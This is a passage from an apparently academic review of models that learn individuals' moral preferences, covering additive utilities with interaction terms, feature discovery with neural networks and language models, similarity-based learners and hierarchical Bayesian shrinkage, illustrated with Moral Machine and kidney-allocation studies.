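Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the selfish utility:

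U⁰ᵢ = Rᵢ − δᵢDᵢ

Dᵢ measures how far an action breaks a rule that matters to person i, and δᵢ measures how much i minds. Because the penalty is part of i's utility, anyone who cares about i also gives some weight to i's rules. This seems right, since people hesitate to ask a vegetarian friend to cook the steaks, even if they eat meat themselves.

A large penalty can imitate an absolute rule quite well until enough lives are at stake. Suppose each life is worth 0.4 and steering into a bystander carries a penalty of 10. If swerving kills one person and saves five, its net score is 1.6 − 10 = −8.4, and the model gives swerving a probability of about 0.02%. That probability rises to 50% when swerving saves 25 more people than it kills, and swerving becomes nearly certain at 40 more. A person with an absolute rule would still refuse. Raising the penalty to 100 only moves the 50% point to 250 more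 people saved than killed.

Penalties of 10 and 100 both predict a refusal in every dilemma that involves a handful of people, so the learner can't tell from someone's consistent refusals which is closer to the truth, or whether the rule has any limit. This uncertainty hardly matters for predicting answers to ordinary dilemmas, but it matters a great deal if an agent is going to act on the weights in a case with much higher stakes.

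### Considerations that matter only in combination

Another problem is that the weights in the worked example give an adult who crosses on red a negative score, 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. If one option saved this jaywalker and the other saved nobody, the model would predict that the respondent lets the jaywalker die 57% of the time, though hardly anybody thinks like that. Somebody dies either way in every Moral Machine dilemma, so this choice never comes up, and a learner could arrive at weights like these without any sign that they were wrong.

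More plausibly, crossing on red weakens a person's claim to be saved without becoming a reason to let them die. Suppose it halves the claim. The boy's score is then still 0.7, half of 1.4, but the adult jaywalker's is now 0.2. An additive model can reproduce this with an interaction term, a weight that applies only when two features occur together. The penalty for crossing on red becomes −0.2 per person, with a further −0.5 if the person is a child.

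*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) gave this kind of objection its name. Kagan criticized a common style of argument in ethics, in which a philosopher describes two cases that differ in a single factor, finds that neither is morally worse, and concludes that the factor never matters. The argument works only if a factor carries the same weight in every case. A learner that estimates the importance of a red light from one set of dilemmas and applies that estimate to another relies on the same assumption.

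A model with separate weights for happiness and virtue can't represent Kant's view of happiness, which Brown (2020) discusses in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. On this view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. With separate weights, happiness always makes the same difference. The model can represent the view if it gives happiness a weight of −1 and happiness combined with virtue a weight of +2, because happiness then adds 1 for the virtuous and subtracts 1 for the vicious. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention a more everyday case, in which the weight on kin depends on the parent's role. Parents may normally put their own child first, but a parent who is chaperoning a school trip owes the same care to every child.

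*A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling, 2021) sets out exactly which patterns are impossible. In its version of the model, each factor has the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and one should act if the weighted sum is positive. No weights can fit a pattern in which one should act only when exactly one of two factors is present. When both are present, the sum must be negative, so w₁ + w₂ < 0. When neither is present, the sum must also be negative, so −w₁ − w₂ < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is a contradiction.

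Keeling's main argument concerns two much more common patterns. In the first, either of two reasons is enough on its own, as when one has promised to give to the homeless and giving would also be kind. In the second, both reasons are necessary, as when a witness should testify only if the testimony is honest and serves justice. Keeling proves that the same threshold can't account for both patterns. Changing the threshold from case to case would help, but he objects that nothing in our deliberation seems to correspond to the change.

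This argument is weaker against a model of choices between two options, because the value of the other option sets the threshold. With the original weights, a single pedestrian outscores two adults worth 0.8 together only if the pedestrian is both a child and crossing on green. Either feature is enough to outscore a dog that the respondent values at 0.3, since a child on red scores 0.7 and an adult on green scores 0.4. The model still cannot produce the "exactly one" pattern without an interaction term.

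### Choosing the features so that they do add up

Another reply keeps the additive model but changes the features. In one of Keeling's examples, a bomb goes off if exactly one of two villains reaches a switch. The effects of the villains' positions can't simply be added, but their positions matter only because of the bomb, so an additive model can use the feature "the bomb goes off" instead. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends additivity along these lines. He holds that the goodness of a thing is the sum of the goodness of its features, counting only those that have value in their own right.

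Brown shows that this reply can always succeed, at least in theory. In Kant's example, Brown gives the four possible outcomes the values 6 (virtuous and happy), 4 (virtuous and unhappy), 2 (vicious and unhappy) and 0 (vicious and happy). His method counts the absence of each outcome as a part with its own value. Not being both vicious and happy is worth 4, not being both vicious and unhappy is worth 2, not being both virtuous and unhappy is worth 0, and not being both virtuous and happy is worth −2. A virtuous and happy person has the first three parts, which add up to 6. Adding up the parts also gives the right values for the other three outcomes.

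That is a good answer for a philosopher who wants to know whether additivity rules out Kant's view, but it is useless for a learner, because there are as many parts as outcomes. With 18 yes-or-no features there would be 262,144 parts, and the learner could infer nothing useful about the others from a judgment about one combination. So the assumption that matters for learning is that values add up over a short list of features that somebody has chosen beforehand. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the same trade-off. With too little structure, a machine learns slowly and generalises badly, and with too much it can't represent the variety of people's real moral views.

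### What the extra terms cost

Interaction terms are a compromise between the short list and the full table of outcomes, but their number still grows quickly. Eighteen features form 153 pairs, so a model with every pair has 171 weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reports how adding such terms affects a model of one person's choices. The researchers fitted each model to part of a person's answers and tested it on the rest. Squared terms let a feature have increasing or diminishing returns, but the effects of different features are still added together, so only the last column of the table allows for combinations.

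| Data | Answers per person | Additive | With squared terms | With all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | not tested |
| Who receives donated food | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | not tested |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 58.1% |

With 45 or 69 answers, the richer models predicted worse because they fitted noise in the training answers. Squared terms helped for only 1 of 200 people in the Moral Machine data, but for 56 of 77 in the kidney data, where respondents answered about seven times as many questions and the patients differed in only five features.

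This supports the additive model as a tool for learning from few answers, but it says little about whether people's values really are additive. The Moral Machine features in this test were the 20 kinds of character, with none for traffic signals. The pairs were therefore combinations such as a doctor and a dog, and the model had no way to represent a special view of children who cross on red. The kidney data, with hundreds of answers per person, would have been a much better place to look for combinations, but there the researchers tried only squared terms. (They may not have missed much. On questions that people had already answered once, the model with squared terms was right 92.5% of the time, and the respondents' own inconsistency capped any model at 93.1%. But the model had probably seen some of the repeated answers in training.)

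Even the additive model did poorly on the Moral Machine data. Its average penalty for assigning low probabilities to the choices people made was 1.005, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 50%. It predicted choices better than chance, but its probabilities were far too extreme. Twenty weights are already a lot to estimate from 69 answers.

Pooling many people's answers makes it feasible to fit richer models. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) describes a simple model of Moral Machine choices that became significantly more accurate when the researchers added six more principles, such as one about the young and the old. But such a model describes people in general rather than Ana in particular.

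Interviews suggest that some people do consider features in combination. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney allocation, two participants said that a patient's dependents matter only if the dependents are young, or if the patient is young and so probably has young children. An interaction term or a new feature for young dependents would capture this. Another participant reported giving more weight to time on the waiting list when the two patients were similar in other ways. The weight may really have changed, which no feature of a single patient could represent. It may also have stayed fixed and only seemed to change, because waiting time decides more cases when the patients differ little in other ways.

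### Priorities that a single dilemma can't show

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify two further assumptions that extra terms don't remove. The first is that people can always reach a decision. Flanigan and Si contrast a choice between saving one's mother and 1,000 people with a choice between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. If the two options in each choice have nearly equal scores, the model predicts close to 50% in both cases. It can't distinguish being torn between strong priorities from not caring, because it uses only the difference between the scores.

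The second assumption is that people can judge each dilemma on its own. Suppose Ana wants self-driving cars not to impose a disproportionate share of deaths on any one group. Whom the car should spare in one crash then depends on whom it spares in all the others, and no description of the two options in that crash includes this. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind cannot be detected from answers to individual dilemmas, even if the learner knows beforehand that the person might hold them.

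## Where the abstract features come from

A short list of features makes learning fast, whether or not the list is right. The learner with only two types of person soon gave one type a high probability for Ana, but it could not learn whether she also cared about children. Modellers have chosen features by hand, searched for them in large sets of choices, and used language models to propose them.

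### Choosing by hand

Kim and colleagues picked their 18 features themselves, including youth, pregnancy, homelessness, whether a victim is a passenger and whether the car has to swerve. Most were easy to think of, because the Moral Machine's designers had already decided what to vary and a modeller could more or less copy their list.

Everyday dilemmas don't come with a list of features specified by a designer, so a modeller may choose the features by hand. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to tell a friend that his business plan is hopeless. A modeller might describe her options by their honesty and kindness but forget to include whether the friend has already resigned from his job. Choosing features by hand needs no data and gives a list anyone can read, but it doesn't reveal what the modeller has left out.

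In an early alternative, *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) did without a list of abstract features and fed descriptions of crash dilemmas straight into a neural network. They tested it on simulated people, whose answers they generated with the 2018 model's choice rule. The network learned the population's tendencies well, and when the simulated moral weights were heavily skewed, it beat a Bayesian model that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. But adjusting the network to eight answers from one simulated person brought no significant improvement, so they dropped that step and used the network to predict what people in general would do.

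### Finding what a simple model misses

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths kept a readable model and used a neural network to find its gaps. Their paper, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, covers 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. The "regret" in the title means errors that a better model could have avoided.

They started with a hybrid model of 22 weights. Twenty are values for the kinds of character, and the other two are hand-picked principles that penalize saving a group if the car has to swerve or if the group is crossing illegally. They then trained a network with more than 3,000 adjustable parameters on the same dilemmas. The hybrid model predicted better with little data, but the network overtook it with enough data, so the hybrid model must have been missing something predictable.

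The obvious way to find out what is to look at the dilemmas where the model's predictions are furthest from people's actual choices. But in a large data set the biggest gaps are mostly noise. If 100 people answer a dilemma on which opinion is evenly divided, the share choosing one side will typically be about 5 percentage points away from 50%. Among 10,000 such dilemmas, the worst will be about 20 points away. If f is the true share, g the simple model's prediction and y the observed share, with noise of variance σ², then on average

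(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the hybrid model with the network's predictions instead of the raw data. The network also makes errors, but with enough training data they become smaller than the noise in the raw data. The differences between its predictions and the simple model's are then a better guide to what the simple model has missed.

The largest gap in the raw data is an example of what they wanted to avoid. In one dilemma, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the people. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. A sample of 649 can't be that far off by chance, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the data. The network predicted 17%, close to the hybrid model's prediction, so this dilemma was no longer a reason to change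 the hybrid model.

The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. In these dilemmas, the car could stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one of them, the hybrid model predicted that 70% of respondents would let the person die, but only 30% of 2,541 respondents did. The penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Giving an adult jaywalker a negative score is the same kind of mistake, but here the data contained cases that revealed it. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals, fitted the model again and looked for the next cluster of errors.

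| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of both | 75.6% |
| Plus six contrasts, such as humans against animals and young against old | 76.0% |
| Plus finer contrasts, such as doctors or pregnant women against other people | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of three features | 76.8% |
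| Neural network | 76.8% |

The final model matched the network, and a person can still read every weight in it. The procedure avoided a blind search through more than 11,000 three-way combinations, but it gained only 1.2 percentage points. The hybrid model had already achieved more than 95% of the network's improvement over random guessing, and adding two hand-picked principles to the character values had gained 3.7 points. For this website, at least, hand-picking worked well on average, and the search mainly corrected errors in particular kinds of dilemma.

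Those corrections include combinations that few modellers would have guessed. Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants.

- Respondents usually save a human over a dog, but they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. The model needed a separate rule for criminals against animals, on top of the low value it already gave to criminals.
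- Adding an adult to each side of a choice between a child and an old person should make no difference in the hybrid model, because the two adults cancel out. It did make a difference when the child's side was crossing illegally. Respondents seemed to excuse a child alone, but less so a child with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons that should have shown no difference showed none.
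- When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, respondents treated that person as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser. They treated a man or a large person in the same position almost as if he or she were crossing illegally. All eight predictions about this held.

The second result applies to Ana's fifth question, about a boy crossing against a red light. A learner that estimated the penalty for jaywalking from cases with adults would probably penalize the boy too heavily.

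The method has two limits as a source of features for individuals. It can only find features that somebody recorded, so it could not discover that respondents cared about, say, whether a pedestrian was looking at a phone. A person also still has to look at a list of errors and see what they have in common. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call this the "method of staring" in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, and they gave the job to a language model. Their reference model was Centaur, which Binz and others had already trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, so they also didn't need to collect millions of new answers. The language model read the simple model's code and its avoidable errors, then rewrote the code. After five rounds, the best rewritten models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The task was to choose between products using four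 experts' ratings, so nobody yet knows whether the method would find moral features as well.

### Asking a language model for the features

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model from the start. The model was trained on a lot of text about why people choose what they choose, and their method turns some of this knowledge into features. For everyday moral dilemmas, they began with 300 possible actions, each represented by an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 4,096 of them, that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Twenty answers can't determine a separate weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, so the aim is to find a few directions in the embedding space that matter. The method has five stages.

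1. It samples 100 pairs of actions, some similar and some very different.
2. For each pair, a language model lists five reasons why somebody might choose each action. The reasons have to be general enough to apply to other pairs.
3. The language model merges these reasons into common themes, and the themes into named dimensions with a description of each end.
4. For each dimension, the language model compares pairs of actions and judges which has more of the quality. It judges every pair twice, in both orders, and the method discards inconsistent verdicts. A version of the logistic choice rule turns the rest into a score for each action.
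5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best matches the scores.

Each action then has ten numbers instead of 4,096, and the learner estimates ten weights for each person in the usual way. The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure.

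The list includes creativity and efficiency but has no dimension named for harm or fairness, which is rather odd for a list of moral considerations. One reason may be that Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the ten dimensions along which the actions varied most, which need not be the ones people care about most. Another problem is that "moral integrity" describes actions that fit one's personal ethics, so the language model has to decide what is ethical before it can score an action. A white lie would get the same score for two people who disagree about whether it is wrong, and the learner could only infer that one of them cares less about integrity.

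The dimensions nevertheless improved predictions. In the experiment, 450 participants each made 20 choices between actions. Wojtowicz and colleagues repeatedly fitted the model to all but one of a person's choices and predicted the one left out. Among participants who only made choices, predictions were 8.1 percentage points more accurate with the discovered dimensions than with ten random directions in the embedding space.

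The other two groups also gave feedback. After each choice, they saw what the model inferred on three dimensions, in statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could affirm or remove each statement. The other could re-rate it on a five-step scale from "downplay" to "prioritize". The learner then chose the weights w that made the following total as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)|w|² + (μ/2)|w − w̄|²

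The second term keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards w̄, the weights that the person's feedback implies, so the feedback acts as a prior and μ sets its strength. The table shows the gains in percentage points. The tuned columns use the values of λ and μ that worked best for other participants, and the live columns use the values used during the experiment. Gains marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

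| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, live | Films, tuned | Films, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered over random dimensions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Affirming or removing, over choices alone | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 (n.s.) | +0.1 (n.s.) |
| Re-rating, over choices alone | +2.3 | +1.1 (n.s.) | +2.6 | +0.5 (n.s.) |

Feedback helped most when the learner had seen few choices, as expected of a prior. But the gains from feedback depend heavily on tuning, and Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot study of about 50 people before using the method in a new domain. The gain from the dimensions themselves is more robust, but accuracy without feedback was low. Even for simulated people whose values were weights on two or three of the ten dimensions, the model predicted only 56% to 59% of held-out dilemma choices after 20 answers without feedback, compared with 52% to 54% for random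 directions.

Random directions are also a weak baseline. A stronger one is principal components analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, regardless of what they mean. Ten principal components capture about 26% of the variation among the moral actions, while the ten named dimensions capture 15%. The named dimensions still predicted better on moral dilemmas, and about equally well on films. So a good part of the 8.1 points probably comes from using directions along which the options differ, which can be found without a language model to think of reasons. The language model's clear contribution is to name the dimensions, which it does without reducing accuracy.

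Names let people check what a model has inferred about them, but the study of 449 people choosing films gives some reason to be cautious about relying on their approval. At the live settings, neither kind of feedback significantly improved predictions about films. Participants in both groups still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback, more strongly than participants in the moral study did. Perhaps people like a summary that repeats what they have just told the model. If Ana says that a description of her values sounds right, it may still be no better at predicting what she will do.

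Language models can also look for features that change how people judge a single act. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about acts in 300 short scenarios. Their system groups scenarios that drew similar judgments, and a language model then describes what each group has in common. Using these features, the system matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time. When asked directly, the same language models matched it about 30% of the time, no better than picking one of the three answers at random.

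An example from Morlat and colleagues shows how such features can go wrong. A farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night, and the system marks the feature "armed attacker" as present. The scenario doesn't support that label if it refers to the stranger, and if it refers to the farmer, it would apply to almost any shooting. The system still put the scenario in the right group. Its features predict the majority's view, and the system would need separate weights for each person to predict Ana's.

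### Learning from similarity instead of a list

A learner can also work without named features if it knows how similar acts are to each other. It predicts the score of a new act x from the acts x₁, x₂, … that it has already seen:

score(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …

Here k measures similarity, and the learner estimates the numbers a₁, a₂, … from feedback. Mathematically, this is still a weighted sum of features, but k determines the features, so nobody has to write them down. If stealing a coin from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay a taxi driver count as similar, a bad score for the first lowers the predicted score for the second.

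Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner does better when its similarities between acts match people's. They collected human ratings of how moral 50 acts were and how similar each pair was, and took alternative similarities from 20 language and embedding models. For each model, a learner spent 1,000 steps choosing among 25 of the acts and receiving their moral ratings as rewards, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the better its learner did on the new acts (correlation 0.63). The correlation rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues counted only the similarities between practised and new acts, which are the ones a learner needs to generalise.

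This is good evidence that human-like similarities help a learner extend moral judgments to new cases. The evidence that they reduce the amount of data a learner needs is weaker. In simulations, learners with better similarities settled on the best act after fewer steps and after trying fewer acts. But Wynn and colleagues computed the perfect similarities in those simulations from the moral scores, so the best learners were given part of the answer. In the experiment with human ratings, every learner had the same 1,000 steps, or about 40 for each practised act, far more than anyone could ask of Ana. Learners with more human-like similarities earned higher average scores during practice but also chose slightly more acts rated below 50 out of 100. Wynn and colleagues report that these additional acts were only just below 50 and that the same learners chose far fewer seriously bad acts.

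The moral scores were also averages over 20 raters. Human-like similarities did not help the learners predict how difficult new acts were, and Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person. Moral disagreements might cause the same problem, in which case the learner would need to know which acts Ana sees as similar.

### When the feature that matters is missing

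All these methods can leave out something a person cares about. The learner then attributes the effect of the missing feature to whatever feature on its list tends to occur with it.

Suppose Ben adds 1.5 units of utility for saving a child and doesn't care whether anyone is a pedestrian or a passenger. Each question sets one child against one adult, one in the road and the other in the car, and the child is the pedestrian in 90% of the questions. The learner's only feature is whether a person is a pedestrian. Ben saves the child 82% of the time, so he saves the pedestrian about 75% of the time, and the learner gives pedestrians a weight of about 1.12. On further questions with the same mix, its best guess is right 75% of the time, close to the 82% it could achieve using Ben's real values. But when the child is in the car, the learner still predicts that Ben will save the pedestrian 75% of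 the time, and he does so only 18% of the time.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the same failure in AI agents. Even when a learned score predicts people's preferences well on test questions, an agent that tries to maximise it can behave poorly, because the agent's actions create situations unlike those in the questions.

Adding the missing feature solves the problem only if the questions separate it from the others. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how often questions do this for two normally distributed features that both count in an option's favour. If one option is better on both, the answer doesn't show which feature matters more. Each option is better on one feature in half of all questions when the features are uncorrelated, but in only about 14% when their correlation is 0.9. A session of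 20 questions would then give about three informative answers instead of ten.

The kind of feedback that Wojtowicz and colleagues collected would only partly help Ben. He could remove the statement that he values pedestrians, but he couldn't tell the learner about children, because the learner can only show him statements about features already on its list.

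## Using the group to guess at the individual

Even with the right features, 13 answers are too few to determine 18 weights, so the learner has to use information about other people. In society-individual dynamics, the second of Kim's mechanisms, the learner starts with the group's average moral weights as a guess about each member, then gradually corrects that guess using the member's own answers.

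### Individuals scattered around a norm

Kim and colleagues express this as a hierarchical model, which estimates individuals and their group together. Each person i in group g has a list of 18 weights, wᵢ. The model assumes that these lists scatter around the group norm in a bell-shaped distribution:

wᵢ ~ Normal(wᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here wᵍ is the group norm, also a list of 18 weights, and Σᵍ is a covariance matrix, an 18-by-18 table. The numbers on its diagonal measure how much group members disagree about each feature. The other numbers measure whether people who give an unusually high weight to one feature tend to do the same for another.

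The learner doesn't know the norm or the matrix beforehand, so it infers them together with the individual weights, using Bayes' rule:

P(weights, norm, covariance | answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights | norm, covariance) × P(norm) × P(covariance)

The first factor on the right applies the logistic choice rule to every answer and multiplies the results. The second makes weights far from the norm less probable, and the last two are the learner's starting beliefs about the group. Because the learner estimates everything at once, Ana's answers shift the estimated norm, which shifts the estimates for everyone else in her group.

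For their starting beliefs, Kim and colleagues used a standard prior that mildly favours weak correlations between features, and they drew the norm from a normal distribution centred on zero:

wᵍ ~ Normal(0, Σᵍ)

The second choice is a bit odd, because the same matrix describes both how much members vary around the norm and how far the norm is likely to be from zero. If everybody in a group agrees about a feature, its variance is small, so the prior for that feature's norm is concentrated near zero. But a group can agree on a strong preference. Sparing humans over pets, for example, was among the strongest average preferences on the Moral Machine. Data from many respondents would largely override this prior, though a handful might not be enough.

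Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a similar model for their six principles but, for simplicity, set all the correlations to zero. So even if people who favour their relatives also tend to favour their in-group, the learner can't use that fact.

### Shrinkage

The effect of the group is easiest to see with one weight. Suppose residents of Ana's town give an average weight of 1 to saving a young person instead of an old one, with a variance of 0.5 between residents. About two-thirds of them then have weights between 0.3 and 1.7. Ana's neighbour Carla thinks the old should come first, and her answers alone point to a weight of −1.

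Each answer is a very noisy measurement of that weight. If the two options are about evenly matched and differ by one unit of the feature, the logistic rule implies an error variance of about 4 for a single judgment, and about 4/n for n judgments. The learner combines Carla's answers with the norm according to how reliable each is:

estimate = norm + B × (own answers − norm), where B = 0.5 / (0.5 + 4/n)

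| Judgments from Carla | B, the weight on her own answers | Estimate | Predicted chance that she saves the young person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.33 | 58% |
| 8 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 24 | 75% | −0.5 | 38% |
| 72 | 90% | −0.8 | 31% |

Carla's answers alone would imply a 27% chance. The pull towards the group average is called shrinkage, and it weakens as she answers more questions.

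The model discounts half of what Carla's first eight answers indicate because most residents whose answers point to a weight that low are less unusual than their answers suggest. About one resident in 44 gives eight answers that point to a weight of −1 or lower, but only about one in 430 has a real weight that low. If the assumptions about the town are right, the residents whose eight answers point to exactly −1 have an average real weight of 0.

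Over the whole town, the learner's average squared error is 0.5 if it uses only the norm or only a resident's own eight answers. If it combines the two, the error falls to 0.25.

These figures assume that the learner knows the norm. If it has to infer the norm from N residents, including the person in question, who have each made eight judgments, the average squared error is 0.25 + 0.25/N. With four residents this is about 0.31, so adding data on three other people achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction in error. A real learner needs more people because it must also estimate how much people differ, and learn 18 weights instead of one.

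### What one weight reveals about another

The covariance matrix lets the learner update weights it hasn't asked about. Kim and colleagues give the example of infancy and pregnancy, which they expect people to value together. Suppose both weights have a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, and Ana's answers to eight questions about babies point to a weight 2 units above the norm. The learner raises its estimate for babies by 1 and its estimate for pregnant women by 0.8. The eight answers also reduce its uncertainty about the weight on pregnant women roughly as much as four direct questions would.

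This differs from sharing features, where a girl and a boy share the weight on youth because a modeller decided that both have the feature "young". Here, the link between babies and pregnant women comes from the data, if respondents who protect one also tend to protect the other.

Learning such links takes a lot of data, though. To illustrate the model, Kim and colleagues randomly sampled 99 respondents from Denmark, who had given 1,287 answers in total. They inferred the Danish norm, the covariance matrix and each respondent's weights, and showed three respondents' profiles, which varied. The model has 1,971 unknowns, well over the number of answers, made up of 18 weights in the norm, 171 distinct numbers in the covariance matrix and 1,782 individual weights. It can still produce estimates because the group distribution links the unknowns. The three profiles must therefore depend a good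 deal on the estimated norm and the starting beliefs, and the illustration doesn't test whether the profiles are accurate.

### The prediction test

Kim and colleagues tested whether the model predicts people's choices. They randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session and kept each person's first 13 answers. They then drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from this pool. The model learned from the first eight answers of everyone in the sample and then predicted each person's other five. Kim and colleagues compared the model with three simpler ones.

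| Model | What the weights describe | Separate weights for each person? | Uses other people's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters and circumstances | No | Yes |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | No | Yes |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | Yes | Yes |

The hierarchical model and the first two benchmarks became more accurate as the sample grew. Benchmark 3 did not, since data about other people don't affect it. Kim and colleagues graph the accuracies but don't list the figures. The smallest samples are weak evidence because four people provide only 20 answers to predict. If a model is right about 75% of the time, chance alone could easily move its score on 20 answers by 10 percentage points. With 128 people and 640 answers, the corresponding shift is under 2 points.

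Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's gain over benchmark 2 to individual weights and its gain over benchmark 3 to the group, but each comparison changes more than one thing. Compared with benchmark 2, the hierarchical model adds individual weights, a group distribution, and correlations between features. Compared with benchmark 3, it adds an estimated norm and the correlations. A fifth model, with individual weights and a norm but no correlations, would have helped to separate these effects.

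The model treated the whole sample, drawn from the website's respondents in general, as one group. Benchmark 3 had to infer from eight answers that a respondent values humans above pets, whereas the hierarchical model could learn this from the other respondents' answers. So the test supports using knowledge of people in general to guess at an individual, but it provides no evidence that knowing someone's country or culture helps further.

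Wiedeman and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though with simulated people. They based the average weights and correlations roughly on the Danish estimates, and created one population with normally distributed weights and five with weights skewed to different degrees. One model estimated a person's weights from eight answers alone, while another combined the same answers with a normal prior around the group norm. The second model predicted better in every population, including the five skewed ones, where the prior had the wrong shape.

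This was close to a best case for the group prior, because Wiedeman and colleagues gave the model the exact norm and covariance matrix instead of making it infer them. Even so, the model did worse than their neural network in the skewed populations. There, an accurate picture of the group, learned from up to 2,000 simulated people, gave better predictions than eight personal answers combined with a distorted picture.

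### How few is few?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say their learner infers other people's values rapidly from sparse observations. The observations are sparse for each person, but the learner needs a lot of data in total. The smallest number they show for their society of 20 is 500 decisions, or 25 per person, and 2,000 decisions come to 100 per person. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' largest sample, the model had only eight answers from each person but 1,024 altogether.

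The simulated observations were also very uneven. The society had two groups of ten, and the learner mostly saw decisions by its relative and other members of its group, as a child might. If nearly all of the first 500 decisions came from its own group, it saw almost 50 per member. It soon had good estimates of these people's weights but remained quite uncertain about the other group's.

Some of that uncertainty arose because the learner assumed each group had its own norm, so what it learned about its own group didn't help it with the other. The two groups in the simulations had similar values, so a learner that assumed a single norm for everyone could have used all the data for both. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention a compromise, in which the norms of different groups vary around a universal average. For example, the learner might expect every group to value kin highly but expect groups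 to differ much more in how they treat outsiders. Such a learner would start with a rough idea of a new group's norm and revise it as it met the members.

### What this means for dissenters

The main objection to shrinkage is that it misreads dissenters as typical. It lowers the average error across a group, but not everyone's. In Ana's town, after eight judgments, it makes the expected squared error smaller for about 11 residents in 12 and larger for the one in 12 whose values are furthest from the norm. If Carla's real weight is −1, the expected squared error in estimating it is 0.5 when the learner uses only her answers and 1.125 when it also uses the group.

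Using the group also biases the learner's errors, which on average make Carla look more like her neighbours than she is. If the learner relied only on her own judgments, noise would be equally likely to make her look more or less unusual than she is. An agent that used the group this way to serve the whole town would tend to underestimate how much its residents disagreed.

The problem gets worse the more alike the learner assumes people are. With a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.5, Carla would have to make 40 judgments, not eight, before the learner's estimate reached 0.

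A learner may also explain away evidence that a person differs from their group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that somebody who cooperates a few times with members of another group may be open to outsiders in general, or may strongly prefer their own group but make exceptions for a few friends. The decisions alone may not be enough to tell which is right. If the person comes from a group that mostly looks after its own, the hierarchical prior will favour the second explanation, and the learner will mistake someone who really is impartial for a typical member with a few friends outside the group.

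### Country as a guide to values

Country is an easy group to use because a website can often infer it from a visitor's location, and it carries some information about moral preferences. Awad and colleagues compared average preferences in the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

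The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and a particularly strong one for sparing women and fit people. A learner that used one global norm would therefore initially put too much weight on youth for a typical Japanese respondent and too little for a typical Latin American one.

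But these differences between averages don't show how much people within a country agree. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so some of the national norms are uncertain. A learner should shrink its estimate of the norm for a country with 101 respondents towards the norms of similar countries, just as it shrinks its estimate of an individual's preferences towards the country's norm.

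A survey with nationally representative samples shows the variation within countries better. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) had about 64,000 people in 60 countries divide a hypothetical $1,000 between two others. Some questions paired a stranger from the respondent's country with someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. Another paired a compatriot with someone from anywhere in the world. In terms of the six principles, the answers reflect how much weight a person gives to all people compared with kin and in-group.

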